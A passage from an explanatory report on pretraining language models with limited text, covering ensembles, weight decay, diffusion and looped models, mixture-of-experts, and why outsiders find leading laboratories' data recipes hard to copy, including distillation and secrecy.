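Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss can go when the text is fixed and compute is unlimited. They limited themselves to 200 million tokens from DCLM's corpus, 150,000 times fewer than in Microsoft's run.

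With the usual settings, extra compute soon stopped helping. Too many passes over the data raised the loss on new text, and so did too many parameters. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each. The lowest loss these settings could reach was an estimated 3.75.

Much stronger weight decay, the pull of parameters towards zero, solved this. The usual setting is 0.1, and the best settings were up to 32 times higher:

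| Parameters | Best weight decay | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 8 |

With these settings, larger models were always better, and the loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

where N is the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, a model with 300 million parameters is 0.17 above the floor of 3.43 and one with 1.4 billion is 0.04 above it, so there is little left to gain from a larger single model.

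An ensemble can get below that floor. Kim and colleagues trained several models on the same text, changing only the random starting parameters and the order of the documents, and averaged their scores for the next token. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a loss below 3.43. The fitted limit for an unlimited number of such models was 3.27, provided that each made more passes over the text, with less weight decay, than would be best for a single model. Each model then memorises a bit too much, but the models pick up different patterns in the text. If the models' size also grows without limit, the estimate falls to 3.17.

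Kim and colleagues calculate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to reach a loss of 3.17, the limit they estimate for infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble they actually trained, five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, had a data efficiency of 3.75, meaning that the standard recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match it. Their best single model had a data efficiency of 2.09. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the 200 million tokens, as their rule of thumb suggests, training the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. That is roughly 11,000 times the compute needed to train a model on the same tokens at the old ratio of 20 tokens per parameter.

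An ensemble also takes more compute to use, since every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distillation. They had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models write text without any prompt, then trained a new model of the same size as one member on a mixture of this text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble's loss was 3.32, the new model's was 3.36, and the previous best for a single model of that size was 3.57. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and takes an eighth of the compute to run.

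More surprisingly, a single 300-million-parameter model could also teach a new model of the same size to outperform it, without any new information from outside. This is consistent with the experiments on model collapse, because the original text stayed in the training mixture.

The gains persisted when Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens, and their fitted curves suggest that data efficiency stays about the same as the corpus grows. But the curves are based on four corpus sizes and on limits that are themselves extrapolated, and Microsoft's corpus is about 18,000 times as large as the largest of the four.

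They also tested the approach on mathematics. They continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens from a collection of 73 billion:

| Training | Average on three mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| With smaller batches | 34.5% |
| With repeated passes too | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
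| All 73 billion tokens, original settings | 39.2% |

Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. The result is impressive for a model trained on 4 billion tokens, but 17.5 is too high, because almost four of the ten points gained over the original settings come from smaller batches, and the run on all 73 billion tokens didn't use smaller batches.

### Dividing a limited budget

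Later work has improved data efficiency further. In Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an ensemble trained on 100 million tokens matched a standard model trained on 1 billion. The ensemble consisted of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each, or 18 billion in total.

A developer with a finite budget has to choose between larger models, more passes and more ensemble members. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, added ensembles to the scaling law of Lovelace and colleagues, which penalises repetition. An ensemble of M models lowers the loss by

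G × (1 − 1/M)^μ,

where G is the most that any number of members could gain and μ is a fitted constant. If μ is 1, two members achieve half of the possible gain, four achieve three-quarters and ten achieve nine-tenths.

They also found that weight decay should be about 2.5 times as high when training makes four times as many passes over the data, or when the model has ten times as many parameters. Earlier scaling laws for repeated text kept weight decay fixed and so made the odd prediction that more compute eventually worsens the best achievable loss. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at about 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The new one reached 3.27 with the same compute and went below 3.20 with ten times as much.

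By Baron and colleagues' rule of thumb, a second ensemble member is worth training once the budget exceeds about

1.4 × 10⁴ × U^1.9 FLOPs,

where U is the number of unique tokens. For a billion tokens, that is 1.8 × 10²¹, or about 3,600 times less than Microsoft's run. With Microsoft's whole budget, an ensemble would make sense only for a corpus of less than about 75 billion tokens, and Microsoft had 29.2 trillion. The rule comes from experiments with at most 400 million tokens, so it could be far off at this size, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of tens of thousands in compute to change the conclusion. Ensembles look more useful for small languages or specialised fields than for general pretraining.

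### Predicting hidden tokens in any order

An ordinary language model trains on the same prediction tasks every time it passes through a document, such as predicting the sixth token from the first five. A text diffusion model's tasks vary between passes because the training program hides a random share of the tokens, from almost none to all of them, and the model predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. A ten-token passage provides ten next-token tasks for an ordinary model, but 1,024 possible patterns of hidden and visible tokens for a diffusion model. To generate text, the diffusion model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

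Diffusion models can learn much more from repeated text than ordinary autoregressive models can. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 models of each kind on between 25 and 100 million tokens. With 100 million, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. They also fitted the repetition law to diffusion models and found a constant near 500, compared with about 15 in the standard estimate for ordinary models. This means that text keeps most of its value for about 100 passes when training a diffusion model.

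*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model trained on 1.5 billion. After 480 passes over a billion tokens, a diffusion model with a billion parameters scored 56% on HellaSwag, compared with 41% for an ordinary model.

Ni and colleagues estimate that a diffusion model needs over 100 times as much training compute as an ordinary model to reach its best performance. It also needs more operations to generate text, 16 times as many as an ordinary model for 16 tokens and 4,700 times as many for 4,096 tokens, assuming one step per token. Chips can do much of this work in parallel, so users would wait less than these ratios suggest, but the developer still has to pay for all the operations. Prabhudesai and colleagues also found that when the amount of unique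 text grows tenfold, the compute that diffusion needs to overtake ordinary training grows about 150-fold.

Both teams gave the ordinary models weak competition settings. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, point out that the comparisons used a weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues had found far too low for repeated text. They repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models and 100 million tokens:

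| Model | Loss with weight decay of 0.1 | Loss with strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model lost its lead, but it isn't necessarily behind, because its training objective gives only an upper limit on its true loss, and Xu and colleagues tuned the strong setting on ordinary models.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, reached a similar conclusion from benchmarks. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens:

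| Training method | Average on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with randomly hidden input tokens | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, with 10% dropout in the feed-forward layers | 51.3% |

Hiding input tokens accounts for nearly all of diffusion's advantage here, and simpler ways to limit memorisation work even better. But Ni and colleagues had also tried dropout, and it didn't close the gap, so the question isn't fully settled. A diffusion model may also need more than 120 passes over the data to reach its best performance.

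Developers can borrow diffusion's practice of training on partly hidden text without changing how the model writes. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the next token both from the normal text and from a copy with some tokens hidden. When added to strong weight decay, this lowered the loss by 0.006 for their smallest model and about 0.03 for the largest, which had 1.4 billion parameters. They estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. The second copy adds another forward pass to every training step, so if fresh text were plentiful, the compute would be better used to train on more of it.

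*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) combines next-token prediction with diffusion in a single model. The best share of next-token training was 98.4% for one pass over the data, 75% for 32 passes and 12.5% for 128. Microsoft lets no dataset appear more than eight times, so on this evidence diffusion would play only a minor role in a run like Microsoft's.

### Using the same layers more than once

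A looped model sends each token through the same layers several times. Sixteen layers looped twice do as much computation as 32 layers, with the parameters of 16. Since a model's capacity for facts depends on its number of parameters, looping should add little room for facts or for memorising repeated text, but it gives the model more steps to use the facts it has stored. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reviews comparisons at equal compute that are consistent with this. Looped models were behind on loss and factual knowledge but level or ahead on reasoning.

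*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) found that looping was not the best use of compute on fresh text, but that on repeated text the best number of loops increased with the compute budget. Adding loops without retuning weight decay took 2.2 times less compute to match the best results from larger, carefully tuned models. Giving each loop its own parameters did not help further, so the sharing itself seems to limit memorisation.

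*How to Loop Your Transformer* (Ekbote, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary models trained on 160 tokens per parameter with two-loop models trained on 80. The looped models saw half as much text but processed each token twice, so the compute was about equal, and they still reached a given loss with fewer FLOPs.

The number of parameters was fixed here, so this result does not contradict the one on fresh text. A small model that has already trained on a lot of text gains little from more of it, so a second loop is a better use of the compute. A developer who is free to enlarge the model can add layers instead. In a test at 300 million parameters, doubling the number of separate layers gave a lower loss than looping at similar compute. Looping is therefore most attractive when the model has to fit into limited memory.

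Adding more loops also stops helping at some point. In the smallest models, which Ekbote and colleagues looped up to 32 times, quality eventually got worse. Looping also slows text generation, because each loop can start only after the previous one finishes. One remedy is to start each loop from the previous loop's result for the preceding token, so that all the loops can run at once. The original version lost much of the benefit of looping, but Ekbote and colleagues recovered it by changing how the model combines that result with the current token.

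*Closing the Loop* (2026) reports another encouraging result. A looped model with 1.4 billion parameters beat an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text, on all 12 benchmarks. It scored 14 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 22 points higher on DROP, a reading test that requires some arithmetic. The comparison needs careful reading, though, because the looped model does more computation per token and so used more compute on the same text.

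*UpLoop* (2026) addresses this objection by training a shallower model at first and using the saved compute for loops later in training. The looped models did better than ordinary models at three sizes, with no more parameters, tokens or training FLOPs. They take more compute to run after training, which matters a great deal for a model with many users.

Looping doesn't remove the need for text either. In *Parcae* (2026), the best number of loops and the best number of tokens both rose as compute increased.

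### More experts for the same compute

Most of the text in Microsoft's run appeared at most two or three times, so learning more per FLOP mattered more to the company than squeezing the last bit out of each token. The main tool for this is the mixture-of-experts layer. In an ordinary transformer layer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller networks, called experts, and works like this:

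1. A small learned component, the router, scores every expert for the current token.
2. The layer sends the token to the experts with the highest scores, eight in Microsoft's case.
3. It adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores.

Doubling the number of experts nearly doubles the parameters but hardly changes the compute per token, because each token still uses only eight. Microsoft AI trained a scaling ladder with each of three numbers of experts. These are the efficiency gains over 256 experts:

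| Type of test text | 512 experts | 1,024 experts |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 1.21 | 1.41 |
| Science and engineering | 1.18 | 1.33 |
| Mathematics | 1.20 | 1.33 |
| Code | 1.20 | 1.39 |
| Multilingual | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| Weighted average | 1.19 | 1.35 |

The first doubling improved the model as much as 19% more compute would have, and the second as much as a further 14%. General knowledge improved most, which is consistent with the additional parameters mainly storing facts. Microsoft nevertheless chose 512 experts, to balance quality against the efficiency of training and running the model.

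Jha and colleagues found that these gains shrink or reverse when text repeats, because repetition harms sparse models more than dense ones. Ni and colleagues saw the same in an extreme case, when they trained models for 96 passes over a billion tokens. An ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, did worse than dense models with either 1 billion or 8 billion parameters.

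Dropout prevents much of this damage. At a rate of 10%, it switches off a random tenth of the network's internal values at each training step and multiplies the rest by 1.11 to keep the average the same. A memorised passage tends to depend on one particular combination of values, which dropout keeps breaking up. With strong regularisation of this kind, Jha and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even after more than 64 passes through the data, though nothing they tried worked as well as training on the same amount of fresh text.

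That fits Microsoft's choice of strong dropout, since the company warns that models as large and sparse as its own are unusually good at memorising. Gao and colleagues found that dropout rates of 10% and 30% in the feed-forward layers helped a lot, but 50% was too high.

### Looking up what usually comes next

A table can also store some of what a model would otherwise have to memorise. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) used this idea in the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small model to GPT-2's loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Nearly 100 records since May 2024 had cut the time from 45 minutes to 39.9 seconds, and Brunborg cut it to 6.7 seconds.

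While the GPUs train the model, the machine's CPUs, which had been mostly idle, go through 37 billion tokens of training text and record which token follows each sequence. At each position, the program looks up the preceding sequence and gives the model the most common next tokens as hints. The model learns how much weight to give these hints, which rarely come from a long match but are usually right when they do.

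Hints greatly improve a model's predictions of quotations. The test text includes passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that appear between one and five times in the 37 billion tokens. Without hints, a model has a loss of 3.4 to 4.6 on such passages, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss is 0.03 to 0.19, which corresponds to a probability of 83% to 97%. Most of the overall gain, however, comes from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

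There are several reasons to doubt that a frontier model would get a sixfold speedup. The small model trains on only a fraction of the 37 billion tokens, so the table gives it access to text it has never seen, whereas a frontier model already trains on nearly all of its developer's best text. A large model also predicts stock phrases well without help. Finally, the table would have to be deployed along with the model, and one built from 30 trillion tokens would cover about 800 times as much text as Brunborg's.

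Lower loss on quotations and advertisements may also do little to improve the abilities developers want. Private code and new research would have fewer long matches in the table.

A more modest version of the idea could still be useful at scale. Large models also learn little from text they see only once, and a table that handles rare quotations might free some of their parameters for other uses. The speedrun has only one small target, so finding out whether the gain lasts would require a scaling ladder with private test text.

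### Do data and model improvements depend on each other?

If new model designs worked only with new data, nobody could measure how much each contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this by crossing one public training recipe for each year with one public corpus for each year. They estimated a 12.0-fold gain from six years of better data and a 3.7-fold gain from better models, both at 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A recipe covers the optimiser and settings as well as the model's design. The recipes run from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, and the corpora from OpenWebText to Ultra-FineWeb, which draws on far more of the web and uses a trained filter.

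Improvements from the recipe and from the corpus seemed largely independent. A formula that gives each recipe and each corpus a fixed number of points, and adds the two, explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

That figure is weaker evidence of independence than it sounds. In an invented example, the old recipe scores 40 on the old data and 50 on the new data, while the new recipe scores 43 and 56. The new recipe adds 3 points on the old data and 6 on the new, so its benefit depends heavily on the data. Yet adding a fixed effect for the recipe to one for the data explains over 98% of the variation in scores, because changing the data affects them much more than changing the recipe. The unexplained 12% in Patel and Han's results could be random variation, which they say is larger for benchmarks than for loss, or it could include a real interaction between recipe and data.

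The paper gives other reasons for caution. Its ten benchmarks are fairly easy, and strict selection may matter less for models larger than the ones it tested. Frontier models also train on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the old rule recommends, so strict filtering would mean repeating the same text dozens of times.

The comparison probably also understates the value of model design, because its role in making large runs possible can't be seen in small runs. As models and clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory runs out and training becomes too slow. Mixture-of-experts layers, more stable designs and faster attention software all let developers train larger models before reaching these limits.

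Their experiment also provides little evidence about repeated text. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOPs are enough for about 6 billion tokens, which is less than one pass through even OpenWebText, with its roughly 9 billion. When text is repeated, the model and the data clearly do interact, because repetition favours looped models and counts against sparse ones.

Repeating data also changes how much a larger model helps. The usual scaling law adds separate terms for parameters and text, so halving the unique text should raise the loss by the same amount for models of every size. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the loss rose more for larger models. A developer who chooses the number of experts by testing on fresh text, but then repeats the best sources five times in the real run, could therefore easily choose too many experts.

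## Why outsiders find the methods hard to copy

Published papers explain most of the methods described so far, including near-duplicate search, trained filters, mixture regressions and rephrasing, often with code. An outsider who has read them all still doesn't know which combination a leading laboratory uses, with which settings and on which text. The bigger obstacles may be lack of access to private text, the large amount of compute needed for trial runs, and the knowledge that experienced researchers have never written down.

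### Secrecy

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine how quickly its models were improving and why. METR spent about 11 weeks on internal data and staff interviews and wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything in the report that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

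Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would add to the risks that METR worries about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

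METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. In its full analysis, METR estimated how much of the speed-up came from compute, data and better algorithms. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and believes much of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The public has to rely on METR's judgement for most of this.

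The redactions show that Anthropic expects the details to help rivals, but not how much they would help. The company was also about to go public and had little to gain from publishing. Past breakthroughs are better evidence of how long a secret lasts. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes how a small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information. Several laboratories released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1.

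In both cases, rivals knew that one big idea worked and could concentrate on it. Outsiders seldom get such a clue about a data recipe. For example, they can't tell from a finished model that its developer switched to a better extractor for mathematics pages, so secrecy probably protects that kind of detail for longer.

### Private and licensed text

Ordinary text is fairly easy for outsiders to get. Marin's open pipeline has about 23 trillion tokens left after cleaning, and Held estimates that recent open-weight models were trained on 15 to 40 trillion. Most of Marin's text comes from a few organisations that publish their processed crawls, such as the Allen Institute, NVIDIA and Hugging Face. Marin's sources even include agents' records of their work, including 142 datasets from one project member.

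The material that experts and environment companies sell, often under exclusive contracts, is harder to get, and so are users' conversations with a popular chatbot. Leading models seem to have trained on some of these conversations. When asked who they are with no other context, OpenAI's models tend to name earlier OpenAI models, and Anthropic's often name earlier versions of Claude. Old chats in the training text would explain this, although some of those chats may have come from the web.

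A company with a much smaller product can collect similar data. In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh Patel describes this for a coding tool built on another company's model. A user asks for a feature, rejects or edits several attempts, and finally accepts one. The tool's owner can then train its own model to produce the accepted version on the first attempt, and penalise it for the kinds of code that users kept rejecting. Patel thinks the result could be better than the original model. That is plausible for the work the tool handles, because the users' corrections are information the original model didn't have.

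### The price of trial runs

Microsoft trained several thousand small models to choose its mixture. Suppose an outsider trains 3,000 models with a billion active parameters each, on 100 billion tokens each. This takes

3,000 × 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs,

a little under 30% of the compute for Microsoft's pretraining run. Magic prices its own runs at about $0.5 million for 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs and $4 million for ten times as much. At those prices, the 3,000 trials would cost between $4 million and $6 million. Few university groups could pay that, but a well-funded start-up could. Marin, an open project, has run just over 1,000 trials of its own.

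Results that hold only at scale make the search more expensive. In Microsoft's earlier model generation, the ranking of two data mixtures reversed only when it trained large models for a long time. Those two runs took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which would cost roughly $14 million to $17 million at Magic's prices. Magic uses less compute. Besides training three small models per change, it trains a model at a tenth of full scale every few weeks and a full-scale one every few months.

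The richest companies can run far more experiments. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Even so, both Chinese companies use much more of their compute for experiments than for final training runs. Some of those experiments must be new research, but the companies would probably need fewer if published methods worked without adjustment.

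Compute therefore limits how many ideas an outsider can test and at what scale, but a moderately rich company can still run a serious search.

### Tests that nobody else has seen

An outsider also needs a reliable way to tell whether a change helped. Microsoft has its nearly 40 private test sets, but other companies can build their own. Magic tests on its own code, private code from other start-ups, and recent research papers with few citations. For mathematics, it had the open model Kimi K3 solve private problems step by step and kept the solutions with correct answers. To test knowledge of particular topics, it has another company's model reword documents, so the model being tested can't score well just by memorising the original wording.

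Magic fits scaling curves to test sets in 167 subject areas. It includes some it cares little about, such as local news and sport, to see where its choice of data makes performance worse. Building such tests takes work and some money, but no secret knowledge.

Developers who rely on public tests may end up with models that do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. This may be because developers of open models choose their data with the public benchmarks in mind. But the private benchmarks may also cover different skills, so the comparison can't show the cause.

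### Fifty times less compute through tens of changes

In Magic's own tests, its model matches the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the training compute. Magic's model, trained with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, has the same loss as DeepSeek's on private code (0.202 bits per byte), a slightly higher loss on research papers (0.407 against 0.404), and a lower loss on worked mathematics (0.647 against 0.678).

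Magic attributes this to tens of changes in model design, optimiser, training objective and data curation, and says their effects multiply. It doesn't describe the changes, and it omits its own models' parameter and token counts from its table of training runs.

A recipe like this is hard to copy even for someone who knows parts of it. Suppose it consists of 40 independent changes, each equivalent to having 10% more compute. Together they are equivalent to having about 45 times as much compute (1.1⁴⁰), but a rival who finds half of them gets the equivalent of only 6.7 times as much (1.1²⁰). The effect of each change is also hard to detect. In the earlier example, with a total loss of 2.000 and an exponent of 0.05, a 10% gain lowers the loss by about 0.002.

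Magic's history suggests that not all its changes were small. Its recipe became 1.9 times as efficient between late 2024 and early 2026, then 11 times by July, and then another 24 times by September. If each change added 10%, the last step alone would have taken 33 successful changes in about two months. More likely, a few changes brought large gains, or the July version had a serious fault. If a few changes did bring large gains, a rival who found only those could get much of the benefit.

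Lower loss doesn't by itself make a model useful, so a company that copied only the pretraining recipe would still have to work on reinforcement learning. After a short run of reinforcement learning, Magic's 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP model solved 31% of a private set of competition problems, compared with 65% for the finished DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic's model with ten times the compute solved 72%. Magic presumes that the other developers used far more compute for reinforcement learning, so the 31% is weak evidence about the quality of the base model.

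The result is good evidence that a small company can find large gains on its own, but weaker evidence that outsiders can catch up with the leaders, because Magic compared its losses only with those of open-weight models. Anthropic or OpenAI may have found many of the same changes long ago.

### Judgement that nobody writes down

Some of what a laboratory knows is in its researchers' heads, and this barrier is the hardest to test. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek. Salaries this high suggest that documents alone aren't enough, though companies also pay for general talent. Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Some move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction, so these moves don't clearly favour outsiders.

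Published accounts show some of what this judgement involves. Magic's first attempts to train larger models kept failing in many different ways, and the company had to make training stable and track down bugs before efficiency research was worth doing. When it scored other companies' models, it found faults in some of the software for running them. Held warns that the part of a dataset labelled "train" may contain a benchmark's test questions. Such problems are easy to describe afterwards, but it takes skill to suspect them before they spoil an expensive training run.

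An older case shows how a large advantage can go unexplained even when the developer publishes a paper. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment that Claude mostly wrote, says that DeepMind's Gopher matched the open models Cerebras-GPT and Pythia on HellaSwag with about a tenth of the compute. Gopher's paper described no algorithm that obviously explained the difference. The source is weak and this is only one benchmark, but data is a likely explanation, since both open models were trained on the Pile, which did badly in Patel and Han's experiment.

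### How far behind the open models are

If these barriers were very high, open-weight models would be years behind, and they are not. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives these estimates of the lag behind the best closed models:

| Area | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Judging photos of furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
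| Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show that the overall lag is growing. The May figure is the latest for general ability. It corresponds to 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI's data also suggest that open models reach similar scores with much less compute. DeepSeek V3.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and scored 146.5, against GPT-5's 150.0. It took about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 16 times higher.

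Users seem to notice the improvement too. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open model that drew wide attention in January 2025. They judge that the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic built its revenue on.

A short lag is surprising for developers with so little compute. Kim and colleagues cited a fourfold yearly increase in pretraining compute. If the leaders' recipes also become three times as efficient each year, their effective compute (compute multiplied by recipe efficiency) grows twelvefold a year. A rival with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would then be about 11 months behind. If the rival also had a trick that made its recipe five times as efficient, the gap would shrink to twofold, or a little over three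 months.

The threefold figure is an assumption, but a four-month lag is hard to explain without help of this kind. The lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks could be explained with much less help.

### Learning from a rival's outputs

Distillation is the most obvious source of that help. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that data matters more than training tricks. His argument depends on distillation, because rivals can use a model's outputs to copy the data but not the tricks.

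The data is affordable. In *What I learned this week*, Patel guesses that a trillion tokens might be enough to capture most of what a leading model can do. At $25 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 4.6, that would cost $25 million. Real projects have used less data. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from Claude. At the same price, those amounts would cost $100,000 and $2.5 million.

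Companies have started to hide their models' reasoning, but Patel doubts this will prevent copying. A user can ask the model to write its reasoning into the answer. A rival can also reward its own model for finding reasoning that leads to the visible answer. When an agent edits files and runs commands on a customer's computer, the customer can record every step.

However, distillation has limits. DeepSeek's R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on a test based on AIME, the school mathematics competition. A student model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9%. Epoch AI says that distilled models often do worse outside the benchmarks, especially at recalling facts, and that a developer probably still has to run its own reinforcement learning to get broad reasoning ability. It estimates that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing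 it.

A model's outputs are also a poor substitute for a pretraining corpus. Having Opus 4.6 write 30 trillion tokens would cost $750 million. So distillation mostly transfers what a model learned in its later training. Outsiders can learn little from it about how the developer filtered web data or how often it repeated the mathematical data.

The short lag also doesn't prove that data matters more than training methods, because methods spread too, through papers, staff who change jobs and open models such as DeepSeek's. A mixture of copied data, copied methods and original work could produce the same four-month lag.

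On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters story from November, reports that Chinese officials had defended distillation at talks in July as a standard technique. The officials said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Distillation is legal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

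A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people who know how Chinese developers work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which show that the practice is common. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 selected answers from o1 into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. But we can't tell from the number of such projects how much of a leading Chinese model's ability came from distillation. Based on evidence from Epoch AI, distillation seems more likely to be one large factor among several than the main one.

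### What probing and open projects reveal

Outsiders can also learn about a model's training by questioning it. For example, they can ask what happened on particular dates and see where the error rate jumps, which shows roughly when the training text ends. Quizzes like this suggest that Claude Opus 4.7 and several later Anthropic models share a pretraining run with text up to about December 2025. They can't prove it, because separate runs could use text that ends on the same date.

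The number of obscure facts a model can recall gives a rough idea of its size, because a model can store only a limited amount of information per parameter. Its tokenizer gives some evidence about the training data. A tokenizer with long tokens for programming terms was probably trained on a lot of code, because long tokens come from frequent text. But developers may train the tokenizer on a different mixture of data from the model.

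Probing a model yields only a handful of facts about a training run with hundreds of sources. It can reveal that two models are related or that old chats got into the training text, but not a filter's threshold, the number of passes over each source, or which alternatives the developer tried and rejected.

Open projects publish this kind of information. Marin has released its list of sources, its processing code and the results of its trial runs, so an outsider can see the mixtures that did badly as well as the one it chose. Its software downloads a fixed version of each dataset from the original publisher, since Marin doesn't republish the data. Any text that has since been withdrawn from a dataset will be missing from later copies, so nobody can reproduce Marin's corpus exactly, but the differences should usually be small.

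Open recipes can also be good ones. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with one-sixth as many training tokens. Some of that reduction may come from distillation, which Olmo 3's pipeline included, and Epoch treats the sixfold figure as an upper limit on distillation's contribution. The public record has a larger gap for runs at the scale of Microsoft's. Only a few companies have published much about runs that large, and almost none have published their failures.

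### Copying a model and copying the process behind it

A company that distills a rival's model gets some of that model's abilities, but not the trial runs, private tests and research staff that will produce the next one. The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who used distillation themselves, warned that relying on it too much could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for others' breakthroughs.

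Copying also takes time. As Epoch AI points out, even a copier that fully understood a new model on the day of release would need, say, three months to train its own. The leader keeps improving in the meantime. Leaders can also keep their best models internal, where outsiders can't distill them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration are unreleased internal ones.

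The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. In Epoch's figures for early 2026, a four-month lag corresponded to 8 index points. If the leaders' pace doubled and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would be about 16 points.

Magic developed its own tests, ladder and recipe in about two years, which suggests that an outsider can also build the process. Copying existing abilities is therefore much easier than producing new ones, but neither is impossible for a capable company with several million dollars to spend on experiments.

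### Would automated research lower the barriers?

Much of the work on data looks suitable for automation. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that automated researchers could find many of the past improvements in training data by testing them. An agent can change a filter, train a small model on the filtered data and keep the change if the model's score improves. It can do this continuously, without knowing why school mathematics problems make good examples for a classifier.

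Agents would help outsiders most where they lack people. They could write extractors for hundreds of websites, look for bugs and test small changes that a team of ten would never have time for. They could also reanalyse Marin's published trial runs for a new target without training anything. Anyone who can run an open model that is good at coding can get this help.

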